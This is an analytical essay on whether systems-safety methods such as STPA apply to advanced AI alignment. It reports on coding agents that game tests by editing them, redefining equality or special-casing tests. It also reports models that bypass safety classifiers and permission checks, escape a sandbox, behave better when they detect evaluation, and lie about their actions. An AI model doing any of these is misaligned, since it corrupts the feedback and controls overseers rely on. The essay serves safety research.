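# Limits of applying accident-based systems safety to advanced AI alignment

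## What systems safety assumes about accidents

Systems safety is the engineering discipline that treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its people and organisations, rather than of its individual parts. Some researchers want to apply it to advanced AI. Joshua Achiam has urged the field to borrow established engineering practice, and a few groups have applied the discipline's main hazard analysis method to AI systems. Many writers on AI alignment respond that the approach developed around aircraft and chemical plants and relies on features of those industries that advanced AI lacks.

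Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. Safety, in the engineer's sense, concerns whether losses occur, whatever anyone intended. The dispute also depends on the operating envelope, the stated range of conditions in which designers mean a system to work safely. In work on automated vehicles, this range is called the operational design domain. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of a car that drives itself without human help, but only under restrictions such as daytime and dry freeways. In many industries, engineers set out their evidence that a system is safe in a safety case, and the National Academies report says this approach depends on someone first defining the operating environments.

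### The component-failure model

Most tools that safety engineers use are fifty to seventy years old and assume a component-failure model, in which an accident is a chain of events that starts when a part breaks or a person errs. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) illustrates this model with a pressure tank. Moisture gets in, the metal corrodes and weakens, the tank bursts at its working pressure, and fragments hit people or equipment. If accidents happen this way, engineers can prevent them by breaking the chain with stronger metal, a spare part, a barrier, or a checklist for the operator. They can also estimate the probability of each event and combine the estimates into a probability for the whole chain.

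That arithmetic only works if the parts operate independently, behave the same in the assembled system as they do on the test bench, and have no feedback loops between them. Failures also have to be random enough for a probability to be meaningful. The resulting number is sometimes badly wrong. Leveson and Thomas mention an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected cells to vent once in ten million flight hours; in 2013, two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks.

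Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, rejects the model mainly because of software, which does not wear out. She argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) that software causes losses by doing exactly what its developers intended, in a system where that behaviour is unsafe. The mistake is usually in the requirements, which rest on a wrong assumption about the equipment or leave out a situation that later arises.

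In the Mars Polar Lander accident, the handbook's clearest example, the sensors and the code both behaved normally. The software had to cut the descent engines at touchdown, which it detected through very sensitive sensors in the landing legs. Unfolding the legs also produced signals in those sensors. Engineers could have expected this, but the software requirements did not mention it, perhaps because nobody planned for the software to be running at that stage. The software engineers had started it early to even out the load on the processor, so it registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

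The old model fits people no better. Operators used to run the machinery by following a procedure. Now they mostly supervise the automation that runs it, and they often make mistakes because they are confused about what state the system is in. Assigning the operator a failure probability doesn't help much in finding out why they were confused.

### STAMP and the control loop

Leveson's replacement is STAMP, an accident model in which losses happen because the constraints on a system's behaviour were not adequately enforced. A safety constraint is a condition that must hold to avoid losses, for example that the pressure in a reactor never exceeds a certain value. In STAMP, a broken part is still one of several ways a constraint can be violated. But Leveson defines risk by how well the controls can enforce the constraints, rather than by the probability and severity of failures.

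The basic unit is a feedback loop. In Leveson and Thomas's running example, the automatic brakes of an airliner, the controller is a small computer, its control action is the command to brake, and the controlled process is the wheels. The computer gets feedback from wheel-speed sensors and from switches that close when the aircraft's weight settles on its wheels. It uses this feedback to maintain a process model, which represents the state of the thing it controls. Here the model is just a few stored values that record whether the aircraft has landed and whether the wheels are skidding. In a human controller, the process model is called a mental model.

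The controller acts on that picture and has no other access to the runway. Many of the accidents that interest Leveson come from a mismatch between the controller's picture and the actual conditions. The handbook describes a landing on a runway so wet that the wheels skimmed over the water. The aircraft's software blocked the thrust reversers in flight, when they are dangerous, and used wheel speed and weight on the wheels to detect a landing. It detected neither, so it kept blocking the reversers, which would have slowed the aircraft. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway into a small hill.

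Control loops form a hierarchy. The flight crew arms and monitors the brake computer, and air traffic control instructs the crew. Managers and regulators, further up, issue procedures and rules and receive reports. The control structure is this whole hierarchy, from devices to regulators. Leveson and Thomas use "control" broadly enough to include insurance, workplace culture and the law.

### The four steps of STPA

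STAMP is a theory of causes. The working method that engineers derive from it is STPA, a hazard analysis in four steps.

First, the analysts agree with the stakeholders on which losses are unacceptable and which system states, called hazards, would lead to those losses under worst-case external conditions. They then invert each hazard to get a safety constraint. For example, "the aircraft slows down too little after landing" becomes a required rate of deceleration within a set number of seconds. Second, they draw the control structure. Third, they identify the circumstances in which each control action would be unsafe. Fourth, they work out how each unsafe action could happen, whether through missing feedback, a wrong process model, a gap in the requirements or a broken part. In this step they also consider cases where the controller gives the right command but it isn't carried out.

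Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, sorts unsafe control actions into four kinds, which look like this for the brakes:

- The controller does not give a command that the situation needs. The computer fails to brake after landing.
- It gives a command that causes a hazard. The computer brakes during a normal takeoff.
- It gives the command too early, too late or in the wrong order. The computer brakes several seconds after it should have.
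- It stops the command too soon or keeps it up too long. The computer lets go before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed.

Leveson and Thomas describe the four categories as provably complete. They also insist that STPA is a worst-case method, so an analyst may not cross an unsafe action off the list just because a backup exists, since the backup might fail.

### The explosion at Shell Moerdijk

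On the evening of 3 June 2014, operators at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands, were restarting a reactor unit after a short stop to replace its catalyst pellets. One step was to warm the reactors by circulating hot ethylbenzene, a liquid everyone believed could not react with the pellets.

Leveson's *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident*, an earlier and longer study than the 2026 paper, describes the chemistry. Too little nitrogen was flowing through the unit and the flow of ethylbenzene was unstable, so some of the catalyst pellets stayed dry. Where pellets were wet, the liquid carried heat away. In the dry zones, the ethylbenzene reacted with one ingredient of the catalyst, heat built up, and a second reaction began to produce gas. The reactor had too few temperature sensors to detect the hotspots.

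Then a protection device made things worse. At 22:16, after the liquid in a separation vessel rose past its maximum level, an automatic system closed the line to the flare, where the plant burns off gas. This kept liquid out of the flare, as the designers intended, but it also trapped the gas. By 22:48 the pressure was climbing faster than the relief devices could handle, and the reactor exploded, followed twenty seconds later by the separation vessel. The blast and burning pellets hit two people working opposite the unit, and some of the debris landed 800 metres away.

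According to Leveson, none of the physical controls failed until the vessels gave way. The safety controller reset itself after the first high-level alarm that night but not after the second, so the gas line stayed shut. The Dutch Safety Board could not establish why the controller did not reset the second time. The 2026 paper treats the missing reset as a design decision. If it was a malfunction, the claim that nothing failed is a little too strong, although the unforeseen reaction and the badly chosen protection logic remain as causes.

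The operators had reasons for turning the heating up at 21:28 and for later not acting on alarms, though both make them look guilty at first sight. They thought the reactor was warming too slowly, and they expected alarms and pressure swings during a start-up. They had never started this unit after a change of catalyst, and their displays did not show how fast the temperature was rising. The automated control system, which its designers had configured for normal production, gave them almost no help.

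Everyone above the operators shared their central mistake, which was to believe that the warm flush was safe. KIVI's *Explosions at Shell Moerdijk*, a note from the Dutch engineers' institute, traces this belief to a 1977 reactivity test with the catalyst then in use. The catalyst later changed, but nobody repeated the test. KIVI's *Boom what happened* summarises a talk by a Shell safety engineer, who explained that the company's runaway-reaction experiments had skipped this combination of catalyst and liquid because the liquid was considered inert. The belief persisted despite similar incidents at other Shell installations. Management relied on operators to notice something strange and stop, and government inspectors mostly checked that the right documents existed. In STAMP's terms, nearly every level of the control structure had a false process model, and the feedback that would have corrected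 it either did not exist or did not reach the people who needed it.

The Moerdijk analysis shows how the method works but does not test it, because Leveson wrote it after the accident, from the official report, and had to guess at parts of Shell's control structure. Better evidence comes from a fertiliser plant where a qualified team had applied HAZOP, the standard hazard analysis of the process industry, before the plant opened. The team recommended 436 actions but missed a flaw that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team that did not know about the fire later analysed the same design, with less than half the people and in less than half the time, and found the flaw. Leveson concedes that there are still very few such comparisons.

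### Two targets and one argument

Critics of systems safety often merge the component-failure model with STAMP, but an objection to the first may not apply to the second. One objection is that AI systems do not break the way valves do, so nobody can multiply their failure rates together. This is a good objection to the component-failure model, and Leveson herself makes it about ordinary software. Leveson and Thomas also answer the complaint that a hierarchy of controllers presupposes obedient subordinates. They warn readers of the handbook that a control structure "does not assume obedience", since a downward arrow in the diagram means only that a channel for commands exists. To challenge STAMP itself, a critic has to argue that nobody can write down the right constraints for an advanced AI system, or that no arrangement of controllers could enforce them.

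The argument against transfer can take that form. It then has four premises:

1. Systems safety assumes parts that do not search for ways around their constraints.
2. It assumes a task that someone can specify, and a bounded range of use.
3. It assumes overseers who stay in charge and can learn from accidents.
4. Advanced AI breaks all three assumptions.

If all four hold, the method fails for advanced AI at the points where alignment researchers most need help.

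The first three premises all have some basis in what safety engineers write. Leveson begins the Moerdijk analysis with the first, assuming that nobody, apart from a few sociopathic individuals, purposely does what they think will lead to an accident. This is surely true of the operators who turned up the heat, since they wanted a working reactor. Critics refuse to assume it of a capable AI system. They recommend a security mindset instead, the habit of assuming that a design has flaws a capable opponent will find. Leveson also maintains that STPA identifies intentional causes of loss as well as other causes, so it is unclear how much the method depends on the assumption.

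Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, addresses the second premise in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* (2025). He describes a traditional process that first defines the operating envelope, then splits it into scenarios and analyses the hazards of each. He notes that general-purpose AI has no defined envelope outside narrow applications.

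The third premise concerns the top of the control structure. Dietterich adopts Leveson's view of safety as control and treats companies, regulators and elected officials as the controller. He judges that this controller is poorly developed for general-purpose AI. Shell now flushes its Moerdijk reactor with nitrogen because of what it learned from an accident there. Industries often improve in this way, but only when an accident leaves people able to learn from it.

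Premise 4 combines three claims that systems safety makes an assumption advanced AI breaks. Each claim could be false, either because systems safety doesn't actually make the assumption or because advanced AI doesn't break it. The claims therefore need testing in turn, beginning with the one about parts that search for ways around their constraints.

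## Components that search for ways around constraints

Most of the writers who claim that systems safety assumes components do not search for ways around their constraints take computer security as their model. Security engineers have always faced opponents who search for ways around defenses, and these writers think AI safety needs the same security mindset.

### The security mindset

Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, an article from an online encyclopedia of alignment ideas, quotes the cryptographer Bruce Schneier on how security differs from engineering. He says good engineers think about how to make things work, while the security mindset means "thinking about how things can be made to fail". The article also quotes his example of SmartWater, a liquid with an identifier unique to its owner, who paints it on valuables to prove ownership. When Schneier heard about it, he thought of painting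 it on someone else's valuables and calling the police.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks many careful programmers have only half of this habit. In MIRI's fictional dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, he calls imagining attacks and blocking each one "ordinary paranoia." A programmer with ordinary paranoia worries that someone will steal the file of users' passwords, so he encrypts the file and hides the key. A programmer with the security mindset is bothered by having to assume that nobody can read the file, so she stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled form that the computer can compute from the password but cannot turn back into it. The computer can then check passwords without storing them, so she doesn't have to guess every way a thief might reach them.

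Yudkowsky also explains why ordinary testing misses inputs that an attacker finds. Suppose a program takes one kilobyte of input, which allows about 10^2,400 different inputs, and 10^100 of these make it misbehave. Testing a billion random inputs a second would not hit a bad one before the end of the universe, but someone who understands the program may still find one. He adds that optimization matters more here than the presence of an adversary. Any process that selects strongly for particular outcomes can push a system into states its designers never imagined, even if nobody means harm.

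Arbital puts the contrast in terms of logic. Let *d* stand for a design and *a* for an attack:

- Ordinary engineering: ∃*d* Works(*d*). There is a design that works.
- Security: ∃*d* ∀*a* Survives(*d*, *a*). There is a design that survives every attack the opponent can think of.

Attackers search for a cipher's weaknesses, whereas traffic and weather put loads on a bridge without anything selecting the worst one. A cryptographer whose cipher has survived every attack so far therefore has only some evidence about the next attack, while an engineer who finds one bridge that stands up has solved the ordinary problem. Arbital calls this comparison a metaphor, and it is a loose one, because a bridge also has to carry every load within its range.

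The same article says that an AI system should not be an adversary if everything goes right, though it calls that a large "if". Its main example is AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that maximises a reward signal. AIXI's inventor, Marcus Hutter, imagined programmers using the signal to train the agent. His student Nick Hay pointed out that the agent would get more reward by seizing control of the signal. Arbital stresses that this would not be a malfunction, and Leveson makes a similar point about software that does exactly what its developers intended.

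### Barriers under search

A system that searches for ways around barriers can make an unlikely failure likely by trying many times. Suppose three barriers stand between an AI system and a harmful action, and each independently misses 1% of inputs. A random input gets past all three with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. If the system makes a million independent tries, the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. With three million tries, it is about 95%.

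This searcher also learns nothing from its failures. If it could detect which barrier had stopped it and reuse whatever had worked on the earlier ones, it would need about a hundred tries per barrier on average, or three hundred in all.

Assuming that safety techniques fail independently is also optimistic. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider ten techniques that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together once in ten billion times. If the failures coincide perfectly, all ten fail together one time in ten, so the other nine add no protection beyond the first.

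Dung and Mai then compare seven alignment techniques against seven conditions in which a technique might fail, such as a sudden jump in capabilities or a model that pretends to be aligned during training. Three of the techniques are cheap and fit the way companies already train models: training on human ratings, training on another AI's ratings, and using a weak supervisor to train a stronger model. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions. Other combinations look better. Debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, and representation engineering, which alters a model's internal representations, share only one clear weakness, which is that models may generalise from their alignment training in dangerous ways. Dung and Mai base these conclusions on argument rather than experiment, and they call the analysis exploratory. They don't measure how correlated the failures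 are, but the shared weaknesses are a good reason not to multiply the failure rates of the three cheap techniques together.

### The systems-safety reply

Leveson would agree with much of this. She warns that a common cause can make redundant devices fail together, and she lists overreliance on redundancy among the systemic causes of accidents. The pesticide plant at Bhopal had many layers of defence, but poor maintenance, flawed design and economic pressure undermined them. The refrigeration, for example, was off. She also wants engineers to design safety in from the start, because checking a finished system with millions of lines of software is infeasible. Yudkowsky makes the same demand in a second dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, where his security expert says that nobody can add robustness to software afterwards.

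Systems-safety engineers have also addressed deliberate attacks. *Systems thinking for safety and security* (Young and Leveson, 2013) introduced STPA-Sec, a version of STPA for security. STPA-Sec shifts the analysis from threats to the system structure that lets them succeed. Analysts follow the same steps as for safety and add deliberate actions only in the last one.

This order makes sense because intent often matters little to the defence. A missile crew that mistakes a friendly aircraft for an enemy may fire on it, whether a sensor broke or someone forged the signal. Investigators may never learn what the person behind a loss intended, and designers have more control over their own system's weaknesses than over the people who might exploit them. Removing a weakness also protects the system against attackers nobody thought of. In 2026, Leveson still writes that STPA does not distinguish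 intentional from unintentional causes of loss. The worst-case rule helps too, because it forbids analysts from counting on a backup, so their analysis already excludes some of the protections that a searching component might defeat.

Systems safety also doesn't expect people to stay within their constraints. Organisations tend to drift towards risk as people adapt to pressure. Managers at the Texas City refinery did not want an explosion, but before it happened they put short-term profit ahead of process safety, ignored warning signs and tolerated serious departures from safe procedure. Leveson proposes that engineers record the assumptions behind a design during the hazard analysis and then monitor whether they still hold. The process industry usually watches for leaks, but she says leaks would not have revealed the growing risk before the major accidents of recent decades.

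The first premise is mostly wrong as a description of systems safety, because the method allows for components that cut corners and people who attack the system. Its weakness is that nobody can prove a list of causal scenarios is complete, since no formal model covers a whole system and the people in it. The developers of STPA-Sec accept this. Leveson and Thomas do claim completeness for STPA, but only for the four ways a control action can be unsafe, not for everything that could cause an unsafe action.

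A gap in the list matters more when something is searching for it. At Moerdijk, the gap in the analysis could have no effect for years, until the conditions for the dangerous reaction happened to coincide. A capable AI system might find such a gap much sooner. The outcome then depends on whether the analyst or the system is better at searching, unless the analyst can remove a whole class of routes around the constraint at once, as the password hash does.

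### An agent that edits its tests

Both sides can try their ideas on a coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs programs by itself. A developer tells the agent to make a project's tests pass. Instead of repairing the code, the agent changes the tests. This is specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of an objective in a way its authors did not intend. The agent's control loop has the same parts as that of the airliner brakes:

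| Part of the loop | Airliner brakes | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Brake computer | Developer |
| Control action | Command to brake | Instructions, then accepting or rejecting the code |
| Controlled process | Wheels | The agent and the files it edits |
| Feedback | Signals from wheel and weight sensors | Test results |
| Process model | Whether the aircraft has landed and the wheels are skidding | Whether the code works |

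The agent can edit the tests because they sit among the project's files, whereas the wheels cannot rewire the sensors. An agent that edits the tests is a controlled process writing its own feedback. The developer sees a row of passes, forms a false process model and accepts broken code. Researchers have built the same loop into their own measurements. SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, runs its tests on the files the agent leaves behind, and *Truthgate* (2026) points out that a cheating agent controls those files.

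An STPA team would probably catch this. The unsafe control action is accepting code that does not work, and the last step of the analysis is to ask how the developer could believe that it works. A diagram of the control loop would show that the agent has access to the feedback. The obvious safety constraint is that the agent must not be able to change the tests, and the obvious way to enforce it is to make the test files read-only.

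*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tested this and several other fixes. It used tasks from SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench, a collection of smaller programming problems, with the tests altered to contradict the task descriptions. The agents were told to follow the description over the tests and to leave the tests alone, so they could pass only by cheating. When a single expected value was wrong, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks.

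The models differed in how they cheated. On SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, Anthropic's Claude models edited the tests in more than 79% of cases. GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 used a wider range of methods, some of which left the test files untouched. They redefined equality so that every comparison returned true, counted calls to a function so that it could return two different outputs for the same input, and wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the output needed to pass it.

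Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them, which helped most with Claude Opus 4.1 because it relied on such edits. Other ways of cheating still worked. Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero, but the agents then did worse on the original, honest tasks. Hiding the tests withholds information that several ways of cheating need, whereas read-only access blocks one that someone anticipated.

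Another fix, close to standard systems-safety advice, was to let agents stop and ask for human help. In the original loop, an agent could only submit, learn which tests had failed and try again, with no way to report that a task was impossible. When Zhong and colleagues added the option to ask for help, GPT-5's cheating on the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Stricter wording cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1% on the simpler LiveCodeBench tasks, but only from 66% to 54% on SWE-bench.

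These results support systems safety, since the same model behaved very differently depending on the loop around it. They also support the rejoinder, because on the SWE-bench tasks no fix brought cheating close to zero without making honest work worse, and an analyst who wrote only the obvious constraint would have missed most of the tricks.

### How often newer models do it

The models tested in *ImpossibleBench* are now old, and an agent can only cheat or fail on its tasks. Newer models do somewhat better on similar tests. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model's cheating rate on impossible coding problems was 37.5%, or 20.0% when the prompt discouraged cheating. The rates for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%.

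*SpecBench* (2026) has 30 large programming tasks that an agent can solve honestly, ranging from parsers for a simple data format to operating system kernels. It compares a program's results on tests the agent can work towards with its results on held-out tests that combine several features. The gap between the two grew with the complexity of the task. Some of the gap may be ordinary incompetence, because a program can pass simple tests and fail harder ones without any gaming. Either way, a developer who looked only at the first set of results would be misled.

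Individual cases can be ambiguous too. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes an agent that wrote a new file into a project's test directory just after noting an instruction that said you "DON'T have to" modify the tests. The paper treats this instruction as a prohibition, but read literally, it means only that changing the tests is unnecessary.

In everyday use, workarounds seem to be rare. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the company, while monitoring internal use, found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers and broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it launched other agents with permission checks turned off. All of this happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. An outside tester also saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment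 it was running in, to read files outside it.

Anthropic judged that the workarounds in internal use were meant to complete the user's task and served no independent goal. In that respect the model seems similar to a Texas City employee who skips a procedure to get the job done, which is behaviour that systems safety expects. But the scale is different, because a rate just under 0.01% would mean almost a hundred workarounds in every million completions.

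The most recent figures are harder to interpret. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a short study presented as tentative, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on an unfinished benchmark of tempting shortcuts, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. In one environment, Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the same line, Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better recognition of tests, so a low measured rate is weaker evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

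### Is machine learning like security at all?

Quintin Pope argues in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023) that intuitions from computer security mislead people about machine learning. Engineers can swap neighbouring layers of a language model and lose little performance, or double its size without redesigning anything else. Swapping the steps of a cryptographic protocol would usually produce nonsense or a security hole.

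Pope's main argument is that a training technique that produces an AI with good values 99% of the time would be very close to a full solution, because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model during training, will not adapt to defeat it. Attackers do adapt, so a defence that blocks 99% of new attacks soon blocks almost none. Pope accepts that users attack deployed models with clever prompts, and that a badly misaligned AI would itself be an adversary. But he thinks the aim should be to avoid creating such an AI, and that a failure that might happen later does not make today's training research adversarial.

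Yudkowsky's distinction between adversaries and optimization partly resolves this. Gradient descent searches for a model that scores well, without any hostile purpose, and will reinforce a loophole as readily as honest work if both earn the reward. Pope advises against rewarding bad actions, but admits that this is not easy because developers often use learned reward functions whose exact shape they do not know. Developers may also reward a bad action without noticing if the reward comes from tests that the agent can edit.

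His examples of robustness are also changes that nobody chose to cause damage. Ordinary engineering handles those well, but the security argument is about the rare cases that a search picks out. The 99% figure is similarly ambiguous. It could mean that 99% of training runs produce a trustworthy model, so a company that trains one model takes a 1% risk. But if it means that every run produces a model that behaves well in 99% of situations, the company's model may search for the other 1% whenever those situations offer a shortcut.

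Pope is right that a component doesn't have to be hostile to search for ways around constraints, and the workarounds that Anthropic caught did not come from a hostile machine. Systems safety can handle such a component as long as analysts find the important workarounds before the component does or remove them by design. To do either, they need to be able to say what the component is supposed to do and where people will use it.

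## Systems without a full specification or a defined range of use

Joshua Achiam thinks people who build advanced AI should write down in detail what it is supposed to do. In 2021, Achiam, who later became OpenAI's head of mission alignment, called the "wholesale rejection of safety best practices from other fields" one of the dumbest mistakes that otherwise very smart people had ever made. A year later, he complained that almost nobody in alignment was calling for a proper specification, which he pictured as hundreds of pages setting out specific behaviours and acceptable error tolerances for each area of application.

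Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who counts himself among the accused, quotes both remarks in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* and explains why he disagrees. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that could do the work of a highly capable person. Byrnes used to be a physicist at an engineering firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and a sensor package for a probe that flew into the sun's corona. He respects their methods, which he says require roughly the following:

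- Engineers know exactly what the device should do in every situation they care about.
- They know what environment it has to work in, including temperatures, vibrations, loads and people trying to break it.
- They understand the device well enough to predict its performance from the properties of its parts.
- They run tests that check this understanding. A test produces many measurements to compare with the predictions, so even a device that passes can reveal something the engineers left out.

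For example, a sensor at his old firm had to report a quantity every so many milliseconds, with noise and drift below stated limits, as long as the surrounding conditions stayed within a stated range.

### An AI that founds a company

Byrnes then imagines an AI that makes its owner a fortune the way Jeff Bezos made his, by founding and running an innovative company. Nobody could have given Bezos a specification in 1994, when the idea of a business like Amazon's later large cloud computing business did not exist. The AI's owner would profit because nobody knew in advance what the AI should do. On a typical day, the AI would work on a task that people today can't imagine, using methods nobody has invented yet. It would judge its success by intuitions it had picked up on the job and make decisions too quickly for people to check.

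This is a strong argument against a document that lists correct behaviours, but a weaker one against a document that sets limits. Societies have never specified what founders should do either, and control them with contracts, audits and criminal law. Byrnes still considers the engineers' methods the bare minimum for AGI, since it has to work the first time. He suggests that the specification and the tests might have to cover the AI's motivation instead of its actions, and admits that he doesn't know how to write them.

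Even much simpler AI lacks a traditional specification. According to the National Academies report, a conventional component has a written description of its function, whereas a learned component has only a set of training examples. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) describes two resulting gaps. The training objective only approximates what developers want. The trained model, in turn, only approximates that objective, because the data are finite, the model cannot represent every function, and training stops before it finds the best solution.

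Some safety engineers accept that this is a problem for their field. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, write that traditional safety engineering relies on well-defined operating contexts, and that certification requires a complete and correct specification before a system operates. They think neither condition holds for AI systems that act autonomously in open environments. But they mainly discuss certification standards for aircraft and car software. STPA requires less than these standards do, since analysts use it partly to find missing requirements.

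### Why a general-purpose model has no operating envelope

Automated vehicles also contain learned components, but their makers can limit where and when the vehicles drive. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) explain in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* that a good description of these limits also covers how conditions interact, such as how a car's speed affects the tightest turn it can make. Some interactions, especially those involving the weather, are almost impossible to define in advance, so the stated limits are often incomplete.

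Christensen and colleagues therefore build the envelope from recorded data. Each record is a list of numbers, such as an aircraft's speed and altitude. For a new set of conditions *x*, record *i* contributes a score α*ᵢ*(*x*) between 0 and 1, which is higher the closer *x* is to that record. The scores from *N* records combine as follows:

α(*x*) = 1 − (1 − α₁(*x*)) × (1 − α₂(*x*)) × … × (1 − α*ₙ*(*x*)), where *n* = *N*

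The new conditions count as inside the envelope if α(*x*) reaches a threshold. If two records contribute 0.6 and 0.5 and the rest contribute nothing, α(*x*) is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, which would pass a threshold of 0.7. To use this method, someone must first choose which quantities to measure. Nobody has a comparable list of quantities for a general-purpose language model, which accepts almost any text for almost any purpose.

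People also keep discovering uses after a model's release. OpenAI promoted GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 for its skill at operating computers. The following week, an OpenAI employee connected the model to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge. After five attempts, it produced an impressive picture (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*).

By November, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis was testing language models by having them control a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model practised a task five times, kept only its own notes and code, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes across ten tasks. It never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano or adding numbers on an abacus. But all the models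 together got only five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

A company that sells a piano-playing robot could define a range of use for it that excludes laundry. This is harder for the developer of the model that runs the robot, because the same model also writes code and fills in forms for customers whose plans the developer doesn't know.

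### Reliability and robustness

One reader of Byrnes's essay proposed the more modest goal of making models succeed at certain narrow tasks 99.99% of the time. Byrnes compared this to engineering a car on a warm, dry indoor track at less than ten kilometres per hour. The car may be 99.99% reliable there, but in cold rain its success rate might drop to 10% or even zero. It is reliable in the sense that it consistently does a particular thing in a particular situation, but it isn't robust, because its performance doesn't survive a distribution shift, a systematic difference between testing conditions and conditions of use.

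Even occasional rain can make the track result almost irrelevant. Suppose it rains on one trip in twenty and the car fails on 90% of those trips. The overall failure rate is then 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.9, or about 4.5%, roughly 450 times the rate on the track. More laps of the track wouldn't reveal this. Engineers have to test in the rain or understand the car well enough to predict how rain will affect it.

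Byrnes thinks language models are much more reliable than robust, and recent work on robots supports him. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios. The models nearly always behaved well when the scenarios were written hypotheticals, but when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, they often misunderstood their surroundings and behaved much worse. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100 runs, even though it knew or suspected that it had.

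The experiments were designed to find failures, so the numbers can't be used to estimate how often household robots would do these things. They do show that good behaviour in text is weak evidence of good behaviour in a robot, and that researchers can discover a distribution shift in simulation, without putting a toddler at risk, if they think to simulate it.

### Specifying losses instead of behaviours

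STPA seems to avoid much of this difficulty because it begins with the losses to prevent and doesn't require a list of correct behaviours. Another reader of Byrnes's essay illustrated this with a device that lightning must never strike. Engineers can treat being outside during a thunderstorm as a hazard and design the system to prevent it, without specifying everything the device does. Similarly, they could leave the company-running AI free to choose its business and specify only what it must not do, such as break the law.

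Byrnes anticipated this reply. He argues that if developers get the AI to obey the letter of a list of prohibitions, a capable AI will find loopholes, however long the list is. If they get it to obey the spirit, they don't need a long list and could just write "Don't do bad things." He sees no reason why it would be easier to make an AI reliably follow the spirit of 300 pages than the spirit of that one line, and nobody knows how to do either.

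The coding agents that found other ways to cheat when they could not edit the tests are good evidence for the first half of the dilemma. The second half is less convincing. Even a well-meaning agent has to know what people consider bad, and on questions such as privacy or medical advice, a long document can include guidance that would not fit in one line. That guidance may prevent mistakes even if it does not improve the agent's motivation.

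The dilemma also applies only to rules the AI itself must obey. An STPA constraint can act on another part of the system. A shed with a lightning rod protects the device whether or not the device can interpret the rule, and a bank can refuse transfers above a certain amount whatever goals the company's AI has. But this works only if something in the system can detect the dangerous state. A bank's computer can easily compare a payment with a limit, but has much more trouble telling whether an ordinary-looking invoice is part of a fraud.

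Roboticists face the same difficulty with machines meant to do any household job. They traditionally define physical safety as keeping the robot out of unsafe states, such as collisions, and have good mathematical tools for this. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, point out that a household robot must also know not to hand an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old, leave a blanket on a space heater, or mix bleach with ammonia when someone asks it to clean the kitchen. They consider listing all such constraints infeasible. An STPA team could write "the robot must not injure a child" in a few minutes, but enforcing it would take a controller that can recognize when a blueberry is dangerous. That controller would need much of the broad understanding that the engineers did not trust the robot to have.

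### Bounding the system around the model

Engineers could also leave the model as it is and limit what it can affect. Jeffrey Snover, an engineer who attended a STAMP workshop at MIT, argues for this in *AI Safety Is a Category Error* (2026). He says that AI is a component, and that only a whole system can be safe or unsafe. For example, a system is unsafe if it keeps a hospital's only copy of its patient records on one hard disk, but the same disk is fine in a network that copies everything to three distant data centres.

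Snover's best example is an app from the television comedy *Silicon Valley* that looks at a picture and answers either "hot dog" or "not hot dog". However intelligent the model inside might be, the system lets it do nothing else. The same model would be much more dangerous if it recommended diagnoses in a rural emergency room with no doctor present. Snover wants engineers to find out how a component fails, decide whether those failures matter in the application, detect them when they occur and limit the damage. He admits that for AI, all of these steps are immature except deciding which failures matter. Language models don't come with a sheet of error rates as disks do, and engineers can't reliably tell when a model is about to make something up.

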